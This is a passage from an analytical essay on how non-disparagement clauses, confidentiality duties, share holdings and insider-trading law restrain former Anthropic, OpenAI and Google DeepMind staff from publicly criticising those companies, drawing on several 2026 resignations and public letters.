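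Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but that is a poor explanation for what he wrote, because he criticised OpenAI in the same words and a ban on improving models would presumably hurt OpenAI's value too.

Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was also narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for the Wall Street Journal, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic". Coxon had moved there because of its reputation for safety, and within months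 concluded that no private company could do this work safely.

These statements are consistent if Coxon thought it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however carefully Anthropic behaved. He was giving an opinion about lawful conduct and did not report a broken rule. An ordinary non-disparagement clause would forbid stating such an opinion, but he probably had not signed one, since companies rarely offer severance to someone who resigns after four months.

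### Agreement from inside Anthropic

The day after Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here". At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he saw no clear sign that one was coming.

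Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. People at other companies joined in, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts within two days.

Hubinger's reply is in one respect more damaging than anything Coxon wrote, because Hubinger is responsible for much of the work he described as unfinished. He also had a job to lose, whereas Coxon had just resigned. The reply is good evidence that senior Anthropic staff can say alarming things about the company in public, but it is not evidence about separation agreements, which Hubinger would not see unless he left.

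Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The blog paddo reports that the company later gave CBS a statement about having some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that chief executive Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blog is a second-hand source for both, but the CNN remark is consistent with what Amodei said elsewhere that weekend. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said "we need to slow down".

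Amodei did not accept Coxon's remedy. In a 12 September essay, which paddo compares with the posts, he wrote that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched, whereas Coxon had objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

Neither Mills nor the Associated Press mentioned any legal threat against Coxon, but both published within two days of his resignation, and a company would normally warn a former employee in a private letter. It is more reassuring that Amodei reportedly agreed with most of what Coxon said, because Anthropic would find it hard to sue him for that.

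But Anthropic could tolerate Coxon's message unusually easily, because much of it resembled what the company itself says. As Ramkumar pointed out, Amodei and other executives often speak about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before selling shares to the public. Some critics even think such warnings help the company. Ramkumar cited David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who accuses people at Anthropic of making gloomy claims to hype their models and raise money. Even if Sacks is wrong, a company will probably tolerate a general warning about AI more readily than an accusation that its managers are incompetent or its chief executive lied.

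### Vendrov's memoir

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) wrote about matters on which the company had no reason to agree with him. The memoir appeared on 26 October and covers October 2022 to May 2023, when he held a junior role.

Several of the episodes are about how Anthropic treated its staff. A recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and said all the co-founders had done so. He could not tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and said yes. He had expected to help decide how the company could deploy AI for good, but found that others had already made most of the decisions, in favour of "boring" uses such as automating customer support. When he told his manager that he never got to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to fit them in.

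Vendrov also criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for giving their assistants the character of a traumatised bureaucrat, which he thought they had done because powerful customers wanted it. He discussed this by phone with a stranger, who claimed to know the co-founder who had persuaded Vendrov to join Anthropic and said he did not trust that co-founder at all. Vendrov does not name the co-founder. He also writes that his colleagues were brilliant and that the leaders were very responsive to criticism.

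He warns readers not to take the memoir as a description of Anthropic. He wrote from memory, gave the gist of conversations rather than the exact words, and changed some personal details. The memoir is good evidence of how one unhappy employee felt, but much weaker evidence about the co-founder or how other employees fared.

Vendrov had signed confidentiality agreements, and he focused on emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them did not go against "the spirit" of those agreements. This could mean that he held back more than the wording required, or that he published things the wording technically covered, trusting that nobody would object. He felt compelled to write because AI companies are so powerful and the public knows so little about their inner workings, and he hoped that former colleagues would fill in the rest.

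### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

A month later, Shaya Zarkesh published a more critical piece, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before writing the letter. One reason was that Zarkesh no longer felt confident "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

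The letter explains how well-meaning people could end up doing harm. Anthropic's staff sincerely believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good. Keeping it ahead therefore seems altruistic, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. The belief also gives staff a motive to think badly of their competitors, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own contribution to the race. Zarkesh admits to having reasoned this way and recognised the full extent of it only after leaving.

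As evidence, Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Zarkesh also gives two examples of safety policies that Anthropic gave up under competitive pressure. It removed its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed its decision to end zero data retention, an option for business customers who do not want the company to store their data.

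Zarkesh concludes in the letter that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the AI race, and that its "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and China have hampered cooperation. But Zarkesh also gives the company a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices, including delaying its next major training run and moving many researchers to safety work.

Coxon had made a similar point about rivals in his Axios interview, saying there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He and Zarkesh did different jobs, so their agreement makes it more likely that the attitude is real. But their accounts are not fully independent, because Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's interview and after hundreds of conversations with people in and around the industry.

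Zarkesh supports both examples with links to public sources. The main inside information in the letter is Zarkesh's impression that Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that might make it fall behind. A confidentiality clause would probably not have covered much of the letter, but Zarkesh could hardly have published it under a non-disparagement clause.

Zarkesh's letter is also a better test of Anthropic's tolerance than Coxon's posts were, because Zarkesh argues that Anthropic helped to build the trap that Coxon said every company was caught in, and praises OpenAI for a recent gesture of good faith. As of early December 2026, the letter is too recent for the company's reaction to show much. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and so had earned some equity before leaving, if the six-month rule that Coxon described applied.

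### The same criticisms under a non-disparagement clause

Probably none of the four signed a non-disparagement clause when they left. Their statements show what the public would not have heard if they had been bound by one. The table compares two similar clauses. The first is worded like the one in Neel Nanda's 2022 agreement, which covered any disparaging remark about the company or its staff. The second contains the safety exception Anthropic has promised since October 2024. The table does not account for any statutory protection.

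| Criticism | Wording like Nanda's | With the safety exception |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma: staff constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most | Probably forbidden | Unclear, as he does not say what they set aside |
| Coxon: Anthropic is gambling with people's lives | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Vendrov: a manager answered his doubts by telling him to work longer hours | Forbidden | Forbidden |
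| Zarkesh: safety policies gave way to competitive pressure | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Zarkesh: hawkish views of China and competitors hampered cooperation | Forbidden | Probably allowed, though a lawyer could call it a political complaint |

The exception would have covered the most serious criticisms, which counts in favour of Anthropic's approach. But it would not have covered much of Vendrov's memoir, even though his stories about the equity pledge and the long hours might help an outsider judge whether employees feel able to object to what the company does. Zarkesh would have needed to check each sentence of the letter with a lawyer, and might have published something shorter and duller.

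### Who is missing from the sample

The old default terms applied to people who accepted severance, and these four people's statements are poor evidence of how free that group feels to speak. Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh resigned, and Vendrov was never asked to sign. Nanda did sign, but he had no serious complaint about Anthropic, and the company released him from the terms. Better evidence would be harsh criticism from someone who took severance in 2023, never obtained a release, and was relying only on Anthropic's July 2024 promise not to enforce the non-disparagement clause.

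Dismissed employees are also more likely than people who resign on principle to complain about bad managers, broken promises about pay or an unfair process. Anthropic's safety exception covers few of these complaints. Some are unjustified, but others could be early signs of trouble.

Coxon also had less to fear than most. He had no Anthropic shares, and he was leaving the industry, so he did not need another AI company to hire him. His fame protected him too. His posts had more than 100 million views, and many readers would have taken a lawsuit against him as confirmation of his warning. A former recruiter with 300 followers and a complaint about promotions would not have this protection, because few people would hear about a threatening letter from the company's lawyers.

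The three who resigned in 2026 were also friendly critics. Sharma praised his colleagues' sincerity, Coxon accepted that Anthropic understood the danger, and Zarkesh was confident that Amodei cared deeply about the world. They may be right. Anthropic hires many people who share its worries, and they will often still think well of it when they leave. But the experience of these three is little evidence of how the company would treat someone who accused its leaders of dishonesty.

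Even with these limits, the four cases count in Anthropic's favour. A person who resigns can tell a very large audience that the company is gambling with human lives, and its head of alignment science and chief executive may largely agree in response. In early 2024, few people who had left OpenAI could have criticised it so strongly without risking their savings.

### What silence shows

Most people who have left Anthropic have published nothing about it. They may be content, too cautious to speak, or bound by a contract not to. The reason is hard to infer from their silence, since three of the four critics were themselves silent for a while, or planned to be, for some other reason.

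Vendrov waited more than three years to publish his memoir, although he had been losing sleep over the company's work since his first winter there. An outsider in 2025 might have assumed he was content, since he had already said that he was under no non-disparagement agreement. Zarkesh waited about three months and wrote that some of the doubts behind the resignation grew stronger during that time. Sharma said in the same post as his letter that he was beginning a period of silence to rest and reflect.

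Current employees also stay quiet out of caution. If Coxon was right that senior people softened their views for the press, they did so even though they had no separation agreement. Within days of his posts, several said openly that they agreed with him. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people start to voice an unpopular or risky opinion once they see others do so. Some former employees may likewise be waiting for others to speak first.

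An outsider can learn very little from one person's silence, whether or not that person signed a non-disparagement clause, because so few people ever publish a complaint. Suppose that 100 people leave a company and 30 of them have a serious complaint. If all are free to speak, perhaps one in five of the 30 will do so. Of the 94 who stay silent, 24 have a complaint, or about 26%. If all 100 had instead signed a clause that kept them quiet, the share would be 30%. Knowing whether a randomly chosen silent person had signed would therefore tell an outsider almost nothing about whether that person had a complaint.

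The difference appears only in the group as a whole. Six critics came from the first company and none from the second. If 30 people each independently had a one-in-five chance of speaking, the probability that all would stay quiet is about one in 800. So if a large group of signers produced no critics, while a similar group of non-signers produced several, there would be good reason to suspect the clause.

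Nobody outside Anthropic can make this comparison, because the company has not published how many people signed. It could publish that number without naming anyone. Former employees who criticise the company could help by stating whether they accepted severance and what they signed, as Vendrov and Nanda did in 2024. A researcher could also survey former staff anonymously and compare the answers of those who signed with those who did not. This would reach people who would never publish their complaints, and the researcher could ask them whether a contract was the reason.

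## What still restrains former staff

People who leave Anthropic without signing a non-disparagement clause are free to call the company reckless, but their confidentiality agreements usually bar them from publishing the internal facts behind that opinion. Many also own shares that would lose value if investors took the criticism seriously. These restraints affect far more people than severance clauses do, because AI companies normally require all new staff to promise confidentiality and pay many of them partly in equity. Careers, friendships and loyalty probably hold some people back too, although the evidence for that is weaker.

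### Confidentiality after leaving

New employees typically promise to keep confidential any non-public information about the company's technology, plans and business. This promise continues after they leave, often with no end date. Trade-secret law imposes a similar duty for valuable technical information. If a former employee breaches either duty, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosures. Most legal exceptions protect reports to officials or disclosures of unlawful conduct.

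Anthropic's standard agreement does not appear to be public, but former staff have described how such agreements limit what they share. Sharma wrote that they stopped him from sharing two internal documents, and Vendrov chose memories that respected the "spirit" of what he had signed. In his memoir, Vendrov recalls a phone call with a stranger about his worries while he still worked at Anthropic. He thought about reporting the call to the company's security staff, then decided he had shared "just vibes and high level thoughts". A former employee who applies that test can publish feelings and general opinions but must leave out most of the facts, so outsiders get the part of the criticism they are least able to check.

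In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tested whether a new model could break into computer networks. Managers cut the planned three weeks of testing to five days to meet a launch date. The model succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts, and an internal memo called the result inconclusive. The release broke no law. The evaluator resigned, took no severance and signed nothing on leaving.

The evaluator is allowed to write that the company tests its models too hastily and that nobody should trust its assurances, but not to reveal the missing weeks, the four successes or the memo. Anthropic's promise to exempt safety concerns would not help, because it applies to non-disparagement clauses and not to ordinary confidentiality duties. The company can reply that its testing is rigorous and release favourable internal results to prove it, since it owns the information. Readers will reasonably find a detailed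 defence more convincing than an accusation without details.

Hinting is also risky, because if the evaluator tells journalists to ask how long the network tests took, a lawyer could argue that the hint discloses the answer. Under American law, an opinion can also be defamatory if it implies undisclosed facts that are false. The evaluator's facts are true, but the evaluator might need the company's own documents to prove it.

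Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how the model broke into the networks would help criminals and competitors. But a former employee could tell the public that managers had cut the test short without revealing anything about the method, and a confidentiality agreement that covers all non-public information forbids both disclosures.

Critics are safest when they argue from public facts, as Zarkesh mostly did. Anthropic's stock-market listing helps a little, because listed companies must publish more about themselves. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning to investors in the company's prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Any former employee may repeat that warning, but a prospectus is unlikely to include internal details such as the fact that a particular test lasted five days.

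### Shares in a listed company

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages more than $40 million each, but holdings vary widely. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, cites an estimate that 598 employees other than the founders became worth at least $100 million. If most of that wealth is in Anthropic shares, about a ninth of the staff hold at least a quarter of the total.

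No comparable figure for former staff appears to be public. Some may hold more equity than most current employees, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in the three years before the listing. A grant worth $100,000 at the start of that period would have been worth about $24 million at the end, ignoring dilution from newly issued shares.

Owning shares gives former staff a reason to protect the company's reputation, even if they have made no promise about what they will say. The strength of that reason depends on how much a criticism would lower the share price. If the evaluator owned 50,000 shares, they would have been worth about $5.6 million when trading opened at $111.50 and $4.4 million at the next day's close of $88.30. By 30 November the price was about $105. A criticism that lowered it by 1% would then have cost the evaluator about $50,000, far less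 than the roughly $1.2 million lost in ordinary trading over the first two days.

Most criticism would probably have a smaller effect than that. Ten weeks after Coxon's posts, investors paid more for the company's shares than the $70 to $78 it had proposed on 10 November. They may have seen warnings about AI in general as nothing new. A specific and damaging fact could move the price much further, but confidentiality would usually prevent a former employee from publishing it anyway.

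Wealth can also make speaking out easier, since someone with $5 million in shares can manage without another job in the industry. Zarkesh's letter appeared a week after the listing, when staff still could not sell most of their shares. If Zarkesh held any, the risk of lowering their price did not delay the letter.

Holding shares gives former staff little influence over Anthropic, so it is a weak alternative to public criticism. In its registration statement, the company reserved 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters for an entity that its co-founders control.

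### When former staff can sell

A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a company lists. Anthropic's lock-up put former employees and consultants in the same group as current staff and non-founder directors and officers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). From the first trading day, the group could sell up to 10% of its locked-up holdings, subject to other conditions. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put this at 315 million shares in the final prospectus.

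More shares become available on 15 December, 5 and 19 January and 2 February, then in stages after earnings reports over the following year. MarketWatch does not report how many belong to former staff. Lock-ups commonly last about six months, and The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that the company was considering longer ones.

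Securities law also imposes waiting periods. In *Shares eligible for future sale*, a sample prospectus from the law firm Cooley, staff who rely on one common resale rule must wait until 90 days after the prospectus date to sell their shares. Other rules allow earlier sales, which is presumably how some former Anthropic staff could sell immediately.

Neither EconoTimes nor MarketWatch mentions any restriction on what shareholders say in public. Once the lock-up ends, former employees can sell through any broker, so Anthropic will be unable to exclude even its harshest critics from share sales, which OpenAI had threatened to do to someone who would not sign.

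Until then, holders have a reason to postpone criticism, because they can't sell before it affects the price. If many are doing so, more criticism should appear as shares are released during 2027. But an increase wouldn't prove that critics had been waiting to sell, because the listing may also prompt people to leave, and more departures would produce more critics. Palazzolo raised the possibility of departures on the first day of trading, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

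### Insider-trading law

American insider-trading law bars people who owe a company a duty of trust from trading its shares on material information that the public lacks. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. The ban still applies to people who have left the company if they learned the information at work. It does not forbid them to speak, but it matters a great deal whether they speak before or after they sell.

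Once the lock-up ends, the evaluator might sell all 50,000 shares in the morning and reveal the shortened test in the afternoon. If the price then fell, the buyers would have lost money because the evaluator knew something they did not, and a regulator would have an obvious case to investigate. If the evaluator published first, they could lawfully sell once the market had absorbed the news, but at the lower price and probably after breaching the confidentiality agreement. Someone who publishes only opinions and public facts, and who knows nothing else that is material, can sell before or after publishing.

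It is hard to say whether a shortened test is material to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Current employees can ask the company's lawyers, but former employees generally have to decide for themselves or pay for advice. A cautious former employee might sell shares and then say nothing for several months, until the information was out of date.

The law also forbids "tipping", which means passing on inside information for a personal benefit so that someone else can trade on it. The benefit can be the pleasure of giving a gift to a friend. But people who reveal information to expose wrongdoing have some protection. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance company had told a financial analyst that the company was committing a massive fraud, and some of the analyst's clients sold their shares. The Supreme Court found no unlawful tip, because the insiders wanted to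 expose the fraud and gained nothing personally. A former employee who gives a safety story to a newspaper without trading is therefore unlikely to break insider-trading law, though they may still breach their contract.

On 23 July 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic might require all employees to use preset trading plans, which reduce the risk for people who sell shares, according to a Chinese-language summary by 茄子 (2026), *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*. These plans, named after the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, let holders fix the amounts, dates and prices of future sales while they have no material inside information, then carry out the sales even if they have since learned something important. Companies usually reserve them for executives, directors and some finance and legal staff. A person familiar with the discussions said Anthropic wanted its staff to keep sharing information freely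 after the listing.

The company had apparently not decided by the time of the report, and no later report seems to establish whether it adopted the requirement or applied it to former staff. A plan could protect a critic from accusations of timing a sale just before a damaging article. But if it spread their sales over a year, they would have a financial interest in the company's reputation for that year.

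### Careers, friendships and loyalty

No former Anthropic employee appears to have said publicly that they kept quiet to protect a career, a friendship or the company. People have reported circumstances that would make such silence understandable, but the silence itself is inferred.

Some former staff speak only anonymously, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that they still feel restrained. Three unnamed former employees were among Nolan's sources who described Anthropic's difficulty in keeping its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anonymity could protect them from a legal claim, a wary future employer or the anger of old colleagues, so it doesn't show which they feared.

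Former staff may plausibly worry about their careers because few companies build the most capable models, and people often move between them. Coxon came to Anthropic from OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders had. A manager at a rival might hesitate to hire someone who had publicly denounced their last employer. But critics can find work outside these companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

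Fore describes Amodei's practice of asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He believes rivals improve after hearing this several times. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic would benefit if people who left it explained why, although his practice involves telling a company privately, not the public.

Friendship may restrain former staff more at Anthropic than at most companies. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. People who leave the company may stay in that social circle. A critic who damaged the share price would make former colleagues poorer and could reduce donations to causes the critic supports, since the co-founders and some staff have pledged much of their equity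 to charity.

Loyalty to Anthropic's mission is the restraint best supported by testimony. Zarkesh described how staff who think their company is safer than its rivals come to excuse its compromises. That testimony is about people who still worked there, but they may still hold this belief after they leave. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Someone who agrees may worry that criticising Anthropic would help a competitor they trust less.

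This worry depends on still thinking Anthropic is the better choice. Nolan reports that some prominent people in AI safety now see the company as a threat. On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Former employees who come to see Anthropic as a threat have less reason to hold back criticism for the sake of safety.

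## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic put less pressure on people to sign than OpenAI did, and it began changing its terms in 2024. In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff were still protesting against contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. OpenAI had the harshest terms of the three, but it has released more of its signers than Anthropic is known to have released.

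### Counting the people OpenAI released

OpenAI told former staff in May 2024 that it was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, and outsiders soon tried to check. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists former employees, drawing partly on AI Watch, a website that tracks people working on AI safety. It estimates that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, but counts only five who had publicly reported a release.

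The name comes from "warrant canaries". A government can order a telecoms company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to mention the order. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received such an order, and delete it if one arrives. In the simpler OpenAI version, anyone free of the agreement could say so in a comment or an email, and the compilers would update that person's entry in a spreadsheet. As more people did this, the silence of the rest would stand out more.

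Both numbers are uncertain. The compilers counted former employees because they could not count signatures, so the 500 includes people who may never have seen the agreement. Several people on the list wrote in to say they had not signed. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, was also not bound by the agreement, either because he refused it or because OpenAI never offered it. The list was also incomplete, so the true number of signers could be higher or lower.

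The figure of five is harder to interpret. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher recently released from his non-disparagement agreement, argued in the comments that most people would stay quiet even if they had been released. He said some were still deciding what to say or worried about other forms of retaliation. Many did not want to be associated with a controversy, and people with no wish to criticise their former employer might not think their release worth announcing.

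Vox's Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, supported him with better evidence. Around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the releases later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others said the same. Nobody had told her they were left out, and she thought an excluded person would probably have contacted her anonymously. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive a message, but those she knew of could get a release by emailing the company.

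If Piper was right, the count shows that people rarely announce they are free to speak. Suppose OpenAI had released 400 of the 500. Five announcements would then be one for every 80 people released, although the count was taken within weeks and others may have spoken later. If 40 people had signed at Anthropic and disclosed it at the same rate, the expected number of disclosures would be 0.5. Even if every signer felt free to talk, one would therefore expect about what has happened, which is that only Neel Nanda has given a public account.

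Critics in the thread were more troubled by the silence of people who had moved into government or safety testing. They named, among others, Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Hilton replied that such officials have good reason to avoid disparaging any company, with or without a contract. Another commenter answered that even if a clause never influenced an evaluator's work, outsiders shouldn't take the evaluator's word for it, and that they can't even ask if the clause is secret.

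The second argument is stronger, and it applies equally to anyone who signed a non-disparagement agreement at Anthropic and now tests or regulates its models. Anthropic has allowed these people to disclose the agreement since July 2024, so they no longer have a contractual excuse for not telling their new employer about it.

### Whether Anthropic's founders are still bound to OpenAI

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some may have signed non-disparagement agreements when they left. OpenAI's 2024 release from these agreements excluded mutual ones. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that this exception covered OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and "likely also Anthropic leadership". Hilton's "strong guess" was that it covered only the original Anthropic departures and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Another commenter asked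 whether to assume, therefore, that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish were still bound, but nobody in the thread confirmed that they were.

No statement from OpenAI, Anthropic or any of the founders appears to settle the question. Piper and Hilton were both well placed to guess, and both sides might want such a promise when a group of senior people leaves together to start a competitor. But Piper stated the Sutskever case as fact and added "likely" only for Anthropic's leaders, so she probably had no direct confirmation about them.

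A founder's criticism of OpenAI would not prove that the founder is free of a non-disparagement agreement either. In the same thread, someone argued that Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, must be free of one because he had criticised the company. Another reader replied that a person under contract might be testing how much they could get away with. The same could be true of a founder, particularly as OpenAI might prefer ignoring a breach to suing a well-known rival.

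If Anthropic's founders signed mutual non-disparagement clauses when they left OpenAI, which is only a guess, then neither side's restraint is good evidence of approval or respect for the other. The clauses would bind only those who signed, so other Anthropic staff could still criticise OpenAI. They would also weaken Anthropic's account of its own severance terms as standard paperwork, because Clark and McCandlish, who publicly defended the company in July 2024, would have known from experience what such a clause is like. This possibility is a reason to ask whether the founders signed, but it is too uncertain to justify blaming anyone.

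### OpenAI after the releases

The Information reports that whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's policy of tying vested equity to non-disparagement, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy. No result appears to be public. In its defence, OpenAI could point to the exception in its separation agreements for government investigations.

In 2026 OpenAI updated its policy for handling whistleblower complaints. The Information described the update as following similar steps by Anthropic, though its headline said OpenAI "one-ups" its rival. The article suggested that the update could push other companies to do the same. One company, which the article does not name, responded to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign for such policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

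Anthropic deserves some credit for moving first, but OpenAI's 2024 promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers covered more public criticism than the safety exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. However, OpenAI made its promise in a statement to a news outlet, while Anthropic made its promise in a published policy. Outsiders have not seen enough current contracts from either company to know which promise has worked better.

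### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind grew out of a resignation over military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She came to object to Google's cloud computing contract with Israel and, from April 2026, to its classified AI agreement with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced that agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. In a letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have a net positive impact on society.

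Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts that Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise Google and that she told the BBC she had decided to disregard it. She also made the contract public. Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses.

The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after examining one contract and interviewing two current employees. The ban in that contract continued after the employee left and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's findings. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had signed as a condition of getting the job. Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George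 Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes staff as petitioning their bosses, but no collective letter about the clause appears to be public. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds.

Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees. It had also recently removed the part of its contracts for new employees that extended the ban after they leave. New employees apparently still may not disparage Google while they work there. A spokesperson told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

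Liguori's experience of internal dialogue was less encouraging. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she says a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting. She also says the company deleted news articles she had shared about it on internal channels if they contained the word "genocide", under a rule against aggressive language. This is one person's account of an unusually bitter subject, and staff who raise technical safety problems may be received better.

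Google's promise resembles the one McCandlish made for Anthropic in July 2024, but McCandlish's covered only safety concerns, whereas Google's, as reported, covers any criticism by a former employee. Liguori's warning that AI "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" might count as a safety concern, but her statement that she was disgusted by Google probably would not. Someone who said the same of Anthropic could not be sure that McCandlish's promise protected them.

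Google's wording is less certain. Breese reports that a Google executive told British staff the company "will not" enforce the clause after people leave. Radar Digital reports that it "does not" apply the restriction, and The A.V. Club reports that it "doesn't plan to". These could be, respectively, a promise, a description of past practice and a statement of present intentions. A former employee would want to know which Google had made before relying on it.

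The closest parallel at Anthropic to DeepMind's clause is the non-disparagement term in some of its employment contracts outside the United States. Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that Liguori concluded from her own research that no other leading AI developer has such a restrictive clause. That may be true of current contracts, but OpenAI's pre-2024 ban was also lifelong. Anthropic's old non-US contracts are not public, so she probably could not have compared DeepMind's clause with them.

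Google may yet go further than Anthropic. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the company was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively, and attributed this to Liguori's campaign. The London office's 1,200 employees were also about to vote on forming a union, and managers worried about losing researchers who would be hard to replace. Google argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, which would let the company refuse to negotiate over the clause. It might still delete the clause to avoid giving organisers a grievance. No amended contract appears to have been made public as of early December.

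### Why an unenforced clause still deters

Deleting the clause may matter even if a company never intends to sue. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is not enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair as an account of why Google wrote it, since employers often copy such terms from older contracts, but it is a plausible account of the effect. The researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X in October that staff were scared to speak about safety and military uses because of their contracts. His post appears in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026).

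Even a small risk of being sued can deter former employees from criticising a company. Suppose a former employee thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will change its mind and sue, and that defending the case would cost £300,000. The expected cost of publishing a critical blog post is then £6,000, and the post earns nothing. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of being sued was "different". A company worth trillions can afford a long case far more easily than an engineer can.

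The risk is real, because another large technology company has enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency ruling from an arbitrator that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former global policy director, from promoting a memoir about the company, according to the Daily Herald. The memoir accused Meta's leaders of sexual harassment and misogyny. Wynn-Williams still testified before a Senate subcommittee the following month. Meta had made no promise like Google's or Anthropic's, so the case is little evidence of whether either would keep its word, but it gives former staff elsewhere a reason to take the clauses seriously.

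Some people also keep a promise because they made it. A former OpenAI employee who had since joined METR commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that financial penalties had never affected any decision they could recall. But they said signing had probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. A company's promise not to sue leaves this motive in place, because the agreement still exists until the company releases the person from it.

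Other people may be more cautious than they need to be. Liguori told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She spoke out before Google had said it would not enforce the clause, and no report mentions a lawsuit against her. Her example may embarrass Google into leaving other critics alone, but few people will want to break the clause to find out whether Google will enforce it.

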